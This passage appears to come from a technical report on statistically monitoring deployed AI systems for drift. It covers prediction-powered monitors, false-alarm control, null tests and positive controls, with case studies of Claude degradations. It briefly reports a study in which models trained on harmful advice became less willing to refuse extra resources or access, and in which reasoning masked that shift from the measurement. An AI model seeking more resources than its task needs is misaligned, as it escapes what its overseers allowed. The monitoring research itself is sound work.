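Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, narrows it by combining a few human labels with many from a judge. For each period it uses a form of the PPI++ estimate mentioned earlier:

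$$\hat R = \eta\,J_{\text{rest}} + (H - \eta\,J_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $H$ is the rate of problems that people find in the sessions they check, $J_{\text{checked}}$ is the judge's rate in those sessions, and $J_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate in the others. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 2,000 unchecked sessions and 14% of 100 checked ones, and people find a real problem in 9% of the checked ones. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is $12 + (9 - 14) = 7\%$. If people check a random sample, their labels remove the judge's bias on average. The weight $\eta$, which the method sets from earlier data, should be small if the judge is poor.

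The alarm rule is

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $L_t$ is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the average rate since monitoring began, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the normal rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest rise that the operator is willing to tolerate. The idea of a tolerance goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which argues that a warning system should ignore harmless changes. This is useful in a busy product, where even a trivial change will eventually pass a test for any difference at all.

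Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small model that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 judge-labelled answers at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the human labels. With a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450. These gains are modest. In most of the experiments the permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm.

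GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, shows where the delay comes from with two simulations. An assistant hallucinates in 28% of conversations, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 30%. Each week a judge labels 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. Over 50 weeks with no change in the rate, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, and the prediction-powered monitor gave none. In the second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The average since the start didn't pass 30% until week 25, and the monitor raised an alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate had reached about 55%.

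The tutorial's monitor was slow even though it was allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm, partly because the method is conservative. In another GLIDE simulation, *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, the permitted false-alarm probability was 20%, but the actual rate across 250 unchanged streams stayed near zero. A cusum is probably better for everyday use if the operator can investigate a false alarm in an hour. The stricter tests make more sense when an alarm leads to something disruptive, such as rolling back a release.

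### Many groups at once

An operator can avoid multiple comparisons by tracking only the overall rates, but may then miss a problem that affects one group. Li simulated a loss of quality confined to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the loss, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same labelling budget.

The simplest way to limit false alarms across groups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 900 tests below 5%, each test is allowed a 0.0056% chance, which widens the limits from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.0. For the betting test with 30 combinations of rate and group, the alarm level rises from €20 to €600. This protects against false alarms for as long as monitoring continues, but roughly doubles the expected delay in the earlier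 example, from 14 days to 30.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study of five common drift detectors, also found that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes. A less strict aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the operator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $kq/m$, and investigates those $k$ groups. Suppose 30 tests produce p-values of 0.0005, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.1. With $q = 10\%$, the fourth value is below $4 \times 0.1/30 = 0.0133$, so all four count as alarms. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would keep only the first two.

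This controls the share of alarms that are false on any one day. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and there is up to a 10% chance of at least one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if a daily monitoring procedure gives a false alarm after a finite time on average, and the operator acts on the first alarm, the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%. Delaying the first false alarm doesn't lower this rate, because if no group has changed, the first alarm is false whenever it comes.

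Some procedures keep the false discovery rate low indefinitely, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that their thresholds rise over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. An operator who expects to monitor for 100 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.001 per day. Their method also lowers the threshold when several groups show evidence of a change at once. It can allow for dependence between groups, which suits usage logs because the same users contribute to all three rates.

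### Did 88% of agents get worse in a month?

*The State of AI Agent Drift* (2026), by the monitoring company agentstatus, reports that 88% of about 6,200 AI agents started giving worse answers at least once in 30 days. The company sent automated tests to each agent and recorded a "drift event" when the result was "significantly worse" than the agent's average over the previous seven days. The company does not define "significantly" or say how often it would record a drift event for an agent that had not changed.

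The 88% is impossible to interpret without that second number. If the detector ran once a day, a false-alarm rate of 6.8% would flag 88% of agents at least once in 30 days, even if none of them had changed. The company reports about 10 million tests in one place and 18 million in another. The lower total works out to about 1,600 tests per agent. If the detector ran after every test and the results were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.13% would flag the same share of agents.

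Let $F$ be the share of unchanged agents that the detector would flag at least once in 30 days. If it catches every agent that really gets worse, the share $s$ that got worse satisfies

$$0.88 = s + (1-s)F \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{0.88 - F}{1 - F}$$

If $F = 10\%$, 87% of the agents got worse. If $F = 79\%$, the figure for a daily 5% test, 44% got worse. If $F = 88\%$, there is no evidence in the data that any agent got worse.

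The company's other figures suggest that $F$ may be high. Nearly all the flagged agents triggered the detector more than 100 times. They averaged about 200 events each, and the average fall was 84 points out of 100. If the "current result" is a single test marked right or wrong, ordinary mistakes could produce this pattern. An unchanged agent that is right 88% of the time would fail about 190 of 1,600 tests, and each failure would look like a fall of 88 points.

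This can't explain all the flags. In a sample of 400 flagged agents, agentstatus found that 56% never returned to their earlier level, whereas an agent that is usually right would do so at its next correct answer. But that finding is hard to reconcile with the detector's design. If an agent gets worse and stays worse, its seven-day average falls too, so it should stop triggering the detector after about a week. Instead, more than 5,200 agents a day triggered it from 29 March until the end of the study.

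Something probably changed at the end of March, because drift events rose from about 2% of tests on 27 March to 21% on 4 April. The company found no major model release on 28 or 29 March that would explain the jump. Since most of the agents were affected at once, a change in the company's own tests or grading is at least as likely as thousands of agents getting worse together. Running the same detector for 30 days on a few agents with frozen models and settings would have helped settle this and given an estimate of $F$.

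## What must be shown before a rate is trusted?

A rate should pass seven checks before anyone relies on it, including the null test missing from the agentstatus study. An operator should run them roughly in the order below, because failing an early check makes the later results hard to interpret.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Frozen definition and judge | A movement in the rate may come from the measurement itself |
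| Null test | The error margins are wrong, or the logging is faulty |
| Positive control | The rate may not respond to real faults, so a steady rate is no comfort |
| Stated minimum detectable change | Nobody can tell what a quiet month rules out |
| Agreement with audited failures | The rate follows something else, such as users' patience |
| Equivalence test | The operator can say that it found no drift, but not that there was none |
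| Decision rule fixed in advance | Someone may have picked the threshold to suit the result |

Two projects that reported results in October 2026 ran many of these checks. Both asked a model fixed questions instead of measuring live signals from users, so an operator can reuse their methods but not their figures.

One is Kaplan's study of harmful medical advice, mentioned earlier. Kaplan tested two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 30 questions about self-interest, 30 about accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. The self-interest questions test, in effect, whether the model would turn down more resources or access than its task needs. Each question in the first two sets is a "stem" with six paraphrases. A model tends to answer paraphrases alike, so Kaplan counted each stem as one independent piece of evidence, much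 as an operator should count a user with many sessions as one.

The other project is LiveNerf, which checks whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has got worse since its release. NinjaHawk began with 2,336 exam and competition questions and asked each one four times (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and a small decline would hardly show on those. NinjaHawk therefore kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right, and has run them every day since 24 September with the same prompts, grading and harness.

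### A frozen judge and a stored reference set

Freezing the judge works only while that model version is available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, lost access to one model version midway through. It also found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

An operator can prepare for this by keeping a reference set like the one in Li's test, a fixed collection of log entries that every new judge relabels. For reopened tasks, the set would contain pairs of conversations that may concern the same problem; for corrections, user turns with the conversation before them; and for contradictions, whole sessions.

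Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that a new judge can differ from the old one in several ways. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each, so someone who read only the comments would probably not have noticed a problem.

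Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it goes into use. If the new judge cannot distinguish good items from bad, the operator should not use it. If it ranks items differently from the old judge, by more than either judge's own rankings vary between runs, the operator should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the strictness has changed, a numerical adjustment is enough. This adjustment works better for scores than for the yes-or-no labels behind the three rates, because a stricter judge also flags different sessions, so an operator will usually have to relabel the baseline period with the new judge.

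A small reference set is enough if the change in the judge is large. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 items, and in *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays caught four of five shifts. Subtler changes require a larger set. When Li used 50 items and rescored one for every 20 new sessions, the monitor caught a real version change in only 7% of runs. The perfect detection mentioned earlier required 200 items, with one rescored for every five new sessions.

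A slow check can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one of Li's tests with the smaller set, the judge became harsher while the system stayed the same, but the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs because the system alarm went off first. To address this, Li waits after a system alarm to see whether the judge alarm follows. With the larger set and a wait of 300 sessions, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had changed the judge's scoring.

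Measuring rare events requires the largest reference sets. In the earlier example, a fall in the judge's specificity from 98% to 97% raised the measured contradiction rate more than a doubling of real contradictions did. In 200 ordinary sessions, that fall adds about two false flags, which could easily be chance. If the new judge repeats all the old flags and adds a few, the operator needs about 800 ordinary sessions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Comparing the two judges' labels is enough to reveal a change, so a person needs to read only the sessions on which the judges disagree.

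### The null test

Kaplan had each of 40 model variants answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples from the same variant typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. But the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which a null test on a single server would not have detected.

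A null test should use the same software as the real comparison. Kaplan (2026) ran such a test with speculative decoding in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or rejects each token. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any real difference in quality must come from a fault in the software. During development, the test exposed two such faults, which would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

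To check a live rate, the operator randomly splits users of an unchanged system into two groups and compares the groups' rates. The operator can use old logs for this. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes repeating the random split about 200 times. If the test is sound, about 10 of the 200 p-values should fall below 0.05, and Microsoft got 9 for one healthy metric.

Microsoft found two faults that could easily affect usage rates too. In one metric, duplicated log entries gave a single user over a million clicks, which pushed all 200 p-values to about 0.32. A real change in that metric would probably have gone unnoticed. Another metric counted an action that only 15 users had taken, so only eight different p-values were possible. Microsoft advises against relying on such metrics at all, and a count of contradictions that affected only 15 users would have the same problem. Across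 about a dozen Microsoft products, typically 10 to 15% of metrics failed the test.

The operator has to split the data by user. Suppose corrections have the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, and the operator's test ignores clustering. If the operator splits users at random, about 50 of 200 p-values will fall below 0.05 instead of 10, and the mistake will be obvious. If the operator splits individual turns at random, each user's turns will be spread across both groups, and the same faulty test will appear to work.

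A random split can't reveal calendar effects, because both groups cover the same days. An operator who plans to compare periods before and after a release also needs the earlier check on weeks when the system didn't change.

### The positive control

A rate that never changes would pass every null test, so the operator also has to make the system worse on purpose and check that the rate changes.

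NinjaHawk did this by lowering the model's reasoning effort, and also by substituting the older Claude Opus 5 for Opus 5.5.

| Deliberate change | Accuracy, in percentage points (± standard error) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

None of the accuracy changes is statistically significant, even at the 5% level, and the test did not detect the swap to the older model. NinjaHawk concludes that a test that can't reliably detect such a swap shouldn't be used as evidence that none took place.

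These trials were smaller than LiveNerf's regular comparisons, which cover ten days at a time and have a standard error of 1.8 points. If the true falls were as large as the measured ones, a regular comparison at the project's 99% confidence threshold would detect low effort about 98% of the time, medium effort about 40%, and the older model about a third. These figures are only rough because the size of the falls is so uncertain.

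Token counts responded much more clearly than accuracy did. They take almost no effort to log, so an operator should record them alongside the three rates. They can show that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse.

Kaplan's positive controls were the graded doses of harmful advice, with 6,000 training answers in every case. The self-interest questions offered the model extra resources or access. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model turned these down and how often a copy trained only on correct answers did.

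| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Reasoning before answering hid the shift at harmful shares up to 75%. At 75%, even about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four fifths of it. The sensitivity of the same questions and scoring therefore depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. An operator who runs a positive control with reasoning on learns little about how well the rate would work with reasoning off.

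Sensitivity also varies with the task. In Kaplan's study of optimizations, compressing a model's weights to 3 bits lowered scores on a seven-point quality scale by 0.1 points for arithmetic word problems, but by 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics. A positive control should therefore use the tasks that people bring to the system.

For corrections and reopened tasks, the control needs real users. An operator can ask for volunteers, explain that some of them will get a weaker setting, such as less reasoning, for two weeks, and choose those people at random. Tasks where an error could do serious harm should stay out of the trial, and volunteers should be able to switch back. If the weaker setting raises corrections from 10% to 15% of turns, about 2,000 turns in each group are enough to detect the increase with 80% power, even with a design effect of 2.9. Reopened tasks take longer to measure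 because of the follow-up window. Volunteers who expect faults may look harder for them, so the trial may overstate how readily ordinary users would react.

For contradictions, the operator can replay stored requests at both settings instead.

If a rate does not change under the weaker setting, someone should read a sample of sessions from both groups. If the weaker setting clearly produced more failures but no more corrections, then users did not notice the failures, users noticed but did not mention them, or the judge missed the complaints. If failures did not increase either, the setting was not weaker for that work, and the operator needs a stronger control.

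### The smallest change that would have shown

Every report of a rate should state its minimum detectable change. The operator should base it on the spread in the null tests, since that includes noise that a formula may leave out.

In Kaplan's study, the smallest detectable shift ranged from about 3 to 23 percentage points. Qwen with reasoning on turned down the extra resources about 95% of the time, and because its answers were so uniform, 30 stems were enough to detect a shift of about 3 points. Answers from Qwen with reasoning off and from Llama varied more, so the smallest detectable shifts on self-interest were about 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, with 35 questions and no paraphrases, they were 11 to 23 points.

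LiveNerf compared two ten-day windows with its first ten days. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points in one and fell by 1.5 points in the other, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. The minimum detectable change was about 6.6 points. It would be about 5 points at the usual 95% threshold, and most of the difference comes from using a stricter 99% threshold.

A 6.6-point drop in accuracy on this panel would lower accuracy on the whole set by only about 0.2 points if no other questions were affected, because the panel's 78 questions make up 3.3% of the original 2,336. The panel is more sensitive because it leaves out questions on which the model is consistent, but this also means it would miss a fault confined to questions that the model used to answer reliably.

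### Do audited failures move with the rate?

A stable, sensitive measure can still track the wrong thing. Kaplan notes that a broken, repetitive output can get a better perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text) than the good output it replaced.

To check a usage rate, reviewers should read a random sample of sessions and decide whether the work was right, without seeing the judge's label or the user's reaction. An angry reply can persuade a reviewer that a correct answer was wrong. The operator then checks whether the rate is higher where reviewers found more failures, for example by comparing the two groups in the positive control.

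Suppose the weaker setting raises audited failures from 20% to 30% of sessions. A rise in corrections from 10% to 15% would be proportional. A rise from 10% to 10.5% would mean that users left nearly all of the additional failures uncorrected. Detecting the rise in audited failures with 80% power takes about 290 sessions from each setting, or some 48 hours of reading at five minutes a session, which is a lot to do every week but reasonable to do once.

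The operator should repeat the audit after major releases, with smaller samples in between, because a rate that agrees with the audit now may stop agreeing if users become less willing to complain.

A benchmark used to detect drift must itself be checked. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 LiveNerf questions, including two later excluded, and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. According to NinjaHawk, choosing questions the model gets right only sometimes also selects ones that are hard to grade. If only the other 42 questions responded to a loss of ability, a 10-point fall on them would lower the overall score by only about 5 points. On a question with a wrong key, the score could even rise as the model got worse. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged, which avoids changing the measure partway through the series, and tested the effect of the faulty questions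 in a separate analysis.

An operator who searches usage logs for borderline sessions to test a judge will find many that people disagree on. Two people should label these sessions independently, and the operator should report results with and without the disputed ones.

### Before anyone says "no drift"

Failing to find a change is easy with a small enough sample. To claim that nothing important has changed, the operator needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The operator first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise larger than the margin and the other against a fall larger than the margin. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin:

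$$-\delta < \hat d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

Here $\hat d$ is the measured change and $\delta$ is the margin. For LiveNerf's later window, the interval is $-1.5 \pm 1.645 \times 1.8$, or −4.5 to +1.5 points. This supports the claim that accuracy on the panel changed by less than 5 points, but not that it changed by less than 3.

A change can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within its margin of 10.

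Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always pick one just wide enough for the result to pass. In the study of optimizations, Kaplan fixed a margin of 0.3 rating points before the run, and compression to 4 bits passed while compression to 3 bits did not. In the study of medical advice, Kaplan calculated the bounds afterwards and acknowledges this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one the data support, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

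An equivalence result applies only to the setting tested. Kaplan showed that the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice, but only with reasoning on. An operator whose system uses several reasoning levels needs a separate test for each.

Showing that a rate has changed by less than a set margin can also take more data than detecting a change. Suppose an operator compares two groups of 20,000 turns each, with a correction rate of 10% and a design effect of 2.9, and finds a difference of 0.3 points. The 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to +1.1, so the operator can't claim that the change is smaller than 1 point. If the true rate hadn't changed, the operator would need about 45,000 turns in each group to have an 80% chance of supporting that claim.

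No amount of traffic would make a comparison of two single weeks precise enough. In the earlier example, unexplained variation between weeks had a standard deviation of 0.48 points, which alone makes the 90% interval extend about 1.1 points above and below the estimated difference. The operator would need several weeks on each side of the comparison, or a randomised holdback.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

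A decision rule states which comparison the operator will make, when they will make it, and what they will do after each result. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify does this for product tests. Some metrics must improve before a release. Others are guardrails, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. Separate tests check for any significant deterioration and for whether the experiment is sound, for example whether the groups have the expected sizes.

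The three rates would work well as guardrails. If a release has to pass all three tests, each can keep the usual 5% level, because a harmful release would still have to pass the test for the rate it worsens. But each added test also gives a good release another chance to fail. With 80% power for each test and independent results, an unchanged system would pass all three only 51% of the time. To guarantee 80% overall, each test needs about 93% power, which takes about 60% more data.

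Suppose an operator decides that a one-point rise in corrections is the most it will tolerate. Its rule for a release might be:

| 90% interval for the change in corrections, after two weeks | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +1 point | Roll back the release |
| Entirely between −1 and +1 point | Report that any change is smaller than one point |
| Entirely below −1 point | Audit a sample before calling it an improvement |
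| Anything else | Collect two more weeks of data, with limits that allow for the second look |

The rule should also name the groups of users that the operator will examine, because a change that stands out in one of many groups will probably look smaller on later data. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven traits, the overall score did not move detectably, but self-interest fell by about 18 points. Because that trait had stood out among seven, Kaplan wrote new questions for it, and the fall on those was 12 points. An operator who notices a jump in one group should likewise confirm it on later data.

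### What a small operator can do

Few operators have enough traffic for all of this, and some don't have permission. A contract may forbid experiments on customers or bar a judge from reading their conversations. These objections are largely right about the live rates. With 200 finished tasks a month and a reopen rate of 10%, the rate would have to double for a comparison between two months to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a contradiction rate of 0.5%, the operator would see about one contradiction a month.

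A small operator can still run the null test, because it needs only past counts for each user, not the text of their conversations. Sherman and Singh (2021), writing for the streaming service Twitch, point out that such simulated tests need no engineering work if the product already logs the metric. The test may show that the operator's volume is too low for a rate to be useful, which would help it avoid acting on noise.

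For everything else, a fixed panel like LiveNerf's is probably the best substitute. The operator can write requests that resemble its customers' work, run each several times, and keep those on which the system sometimes fails. It should check the expected answers before freezing the panel. A positive control then takes an afternoon, because the operator can run the panel at a weaker setting without involving customers. Employees who use the product can volunteer for a small live trial, although they know the product better than most customers do.

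The panel's requests should run through the whole product. NinjaHawk warns that changes to system prompts, context management or tools could affect users without changing LiveNerf's scores. A company that sends its panel straight to the provider's API would miss faults in its own retrieval or memory. Even a full-product panel shows only how the system handles the requests in it. The operator should therefore still read each of the few reopened tasks and corrections, and add any new kind of failure to the next version of the panel.

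## Have these signals revealed real degradations?

Providers have published detailed accounts of three cases in which a deployed AI system got worse, two from Anthropic (in 2025 and 2026) and one from OpenAI (in 2025). Neither company released correction, reopen or contradiction rates, so those rates have to be estimated. For part of the 2026 case, an affected engineering team published figures from its own logs.

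### Three infrastructure bugs, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that ran its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them.

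The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made a model produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other was in a routine that quickly finds the most probable next tokens. For certain batch sizes, the routine sometimes left out the most probable one, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

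Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

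A correction rate would have done no better in the first weeks. Suppose users normally correct the system in 10% of turns, each turn is one request, and a misrouted request doubles the chance of a correction. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate is

$$0.992 \times 10\% + 0.008 \times 20\% = 10.08\%$$

Detecting a rise of 0.08 points with 80% power requires about 2.2 million independent turns in each period, or 6.4 million with a design effect of 2.9. A large provider may have that much traffic, but calendar effects would still hide the change. In the earlier example, the unexplained variation in the weekly rate was 0.48 points, six times the effect of the fault.

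With 16% of requests misrouted, the rate would be 11.6%. For an operator with 2,000 turns a day, the rate would probably have stayed within the control limits of 6.6% and 13.4%. If misrouting had continued at that level, a cusum chart would have raised an alarm in about a week.

Counts for individual users would have been more telling because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to handle the user's next ones. Suppose that each of 10,000 users sends 20 turns, and that the fault is serious enough to raise the chance of a correction to 50%. The overall rate rises only to 10.3%. If the misrouted turns fall on users at random, most users get none and very few get more than one. If they all fall on the same 80 users, the number of users who make at least eight corrections rises from about 4 to about 74. (Some people complain more readily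 than others, so the normal number would be higher in practice. Comparing each user with the same user's earlier rate allows for this.)

Anthropic reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If 0.8% of messages had been misrouted at random, a user who sent 200 messages would have had an 80% chance of being affected. The 30% figure therefore suggests that the fault was concentrated among a minority of users, unless most users sent far fewer than 200 messages.

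The stray characters were easier to detect. English answers almost never contain Thai script, so even a handful in a day would be informative, and simple code can count them without a judge. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Weekly averages can also hide short faults. According to a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. If its correction rate had risen by three percentage points during those hours, the rate for the whole week would have risen by only one.

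### Three product changes, March to April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In force | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
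| Prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in final answers | 16 to 20 April | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

Complaints began soon after the first change. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but it again had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company's early communications implied that users were largely to blame. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to the lower effort setting. A spokesperson said the public changelog had listed that change. The full account followed on 23 April.

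Anthropic had expected medium effort to give slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Quality could easily have fallen more than average for users with unusually hard tasks, and an overall correction rate would not have shown this unless someone computed it separately for those tasks.

The deletion bug affected only some sessions. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found the model forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated changes hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, and one of these changes suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

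An operator could have detected this bug much sooner by tracking resumed sessions separately. If 10% of turns come from resumed sessions, and the bug doubles their correction rate from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 11%. Detecting that rise takes nearly 15,000 independent turns in each period. Within resumed sessions, about 200 turns per period are enough, or about 2,000 turns overall. The contradiction rate in resumed sessions would probably have risen too, because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning is more likely to contradict itself.

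The bug also had a side effect that can be measured without a judge. The shortened requests no longer matched the stored input that makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this explains separate reports of users reaching their usage limits too fast.

The word limit passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means that the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%, a comparison with 200 independent tasks per version has a standard error of about 4 points, and detecting the drop with 80% power requires about 2,900 tasks per version. Live traffic would not have helped much, because the limit lasted only four days, including a weekend, and coincided with the release of a new model. Only data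 from people who stayed on an older model could have shown the effect of the prompt alone.

A shorter fault, in the Claude Code harness, began on 26 January and ended with a rollback on the 28th. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, acknowledged it in a discussion of an independent tracker that tested Claude Code daily on 50 programming tasks. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. If the agent solves about half of 50 independent tasks, a single day's score has a standard error of 7 points, and a three-day average still has a standard error of 4 points.

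Outside estimates of the damage in March and April varied widely. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes that the firm's team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan gives no method or error margin, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan also cites tests by the firm Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. These results are nearly equal and come from different models, so they are not evidence of a decline.

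### What one team's logs recorded

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a user. It covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April 2026.

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar | 24 Mar to 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
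| Visible self-reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |

The share of user prompts that showed frustration also rose, from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards.

The analysis has no error margins, but the rise in interruptions is large enough to show clearly that something had changed for this team. The percentages imply about 15 interruptions in 16,400 tool calls in the first period and about 145 in 12,700 in the last. If interruptions were independent, that difference would be nearly 11 standard errors. They surely weren't, but the dependence would have to inflate the variance about 30-fold before the difference stopped being significant. The choice of denominator doesn't explain the rise either, because interruptions per user prompt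 also rose, from roughly 3% before 8 March to 18% afterwards. Anthropic found a rate of 5 to 9% among Claude Code users in general.

Part of the change was in how the team worked. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February, scaled up to ten or more across ten projects in early March, and later went back to supervising single sessions. The published figures imply about 1,200 tool calls a day in the first period, 6,100 a day from 8 to 23 March and 1,400 a day in the last period. Someone watching a single agent can stop it at the first wrong step, so closer supervision could explain some of the final jump from 5.9 to 11.4. It is a poor explanation for the earlier rise from 1.9 to 5.9, when the volume of work was still growing. New projects may also have changed the mix of work.

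One of the most striking but weakest figures comes from a script the team wrote to look for phrases such as "good stopping point" and force the agent to continue. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the team apparently wrote it only after the agent had begun to use such phrases, so it could not have fired earlier. Searching the old transcripts for the same phrases would be fairer, though still biased, because phrases picked for turning up in March will tend to be more common in March than in February even if the model is the same. The script also changed the harness, and an agent that isn't allowed to stop has more opportunities to go wrong.

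The self-reversals are phrases such as "oh wait" and "no wait". They are not contradictions in the sense defined earlier, because the system announces the change. An increase in them could mean that the reasoning got worse, or just that more of it appeared in the visible answer, as one user complained at the time.

The logs have gaps. Most of the January sessions are gone, so the baseline is only two weeks long. For February, the analysis counts 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, although every prompt needs at least one request. The reported 80-fold rise in requests between February and March is therefore unreliable.

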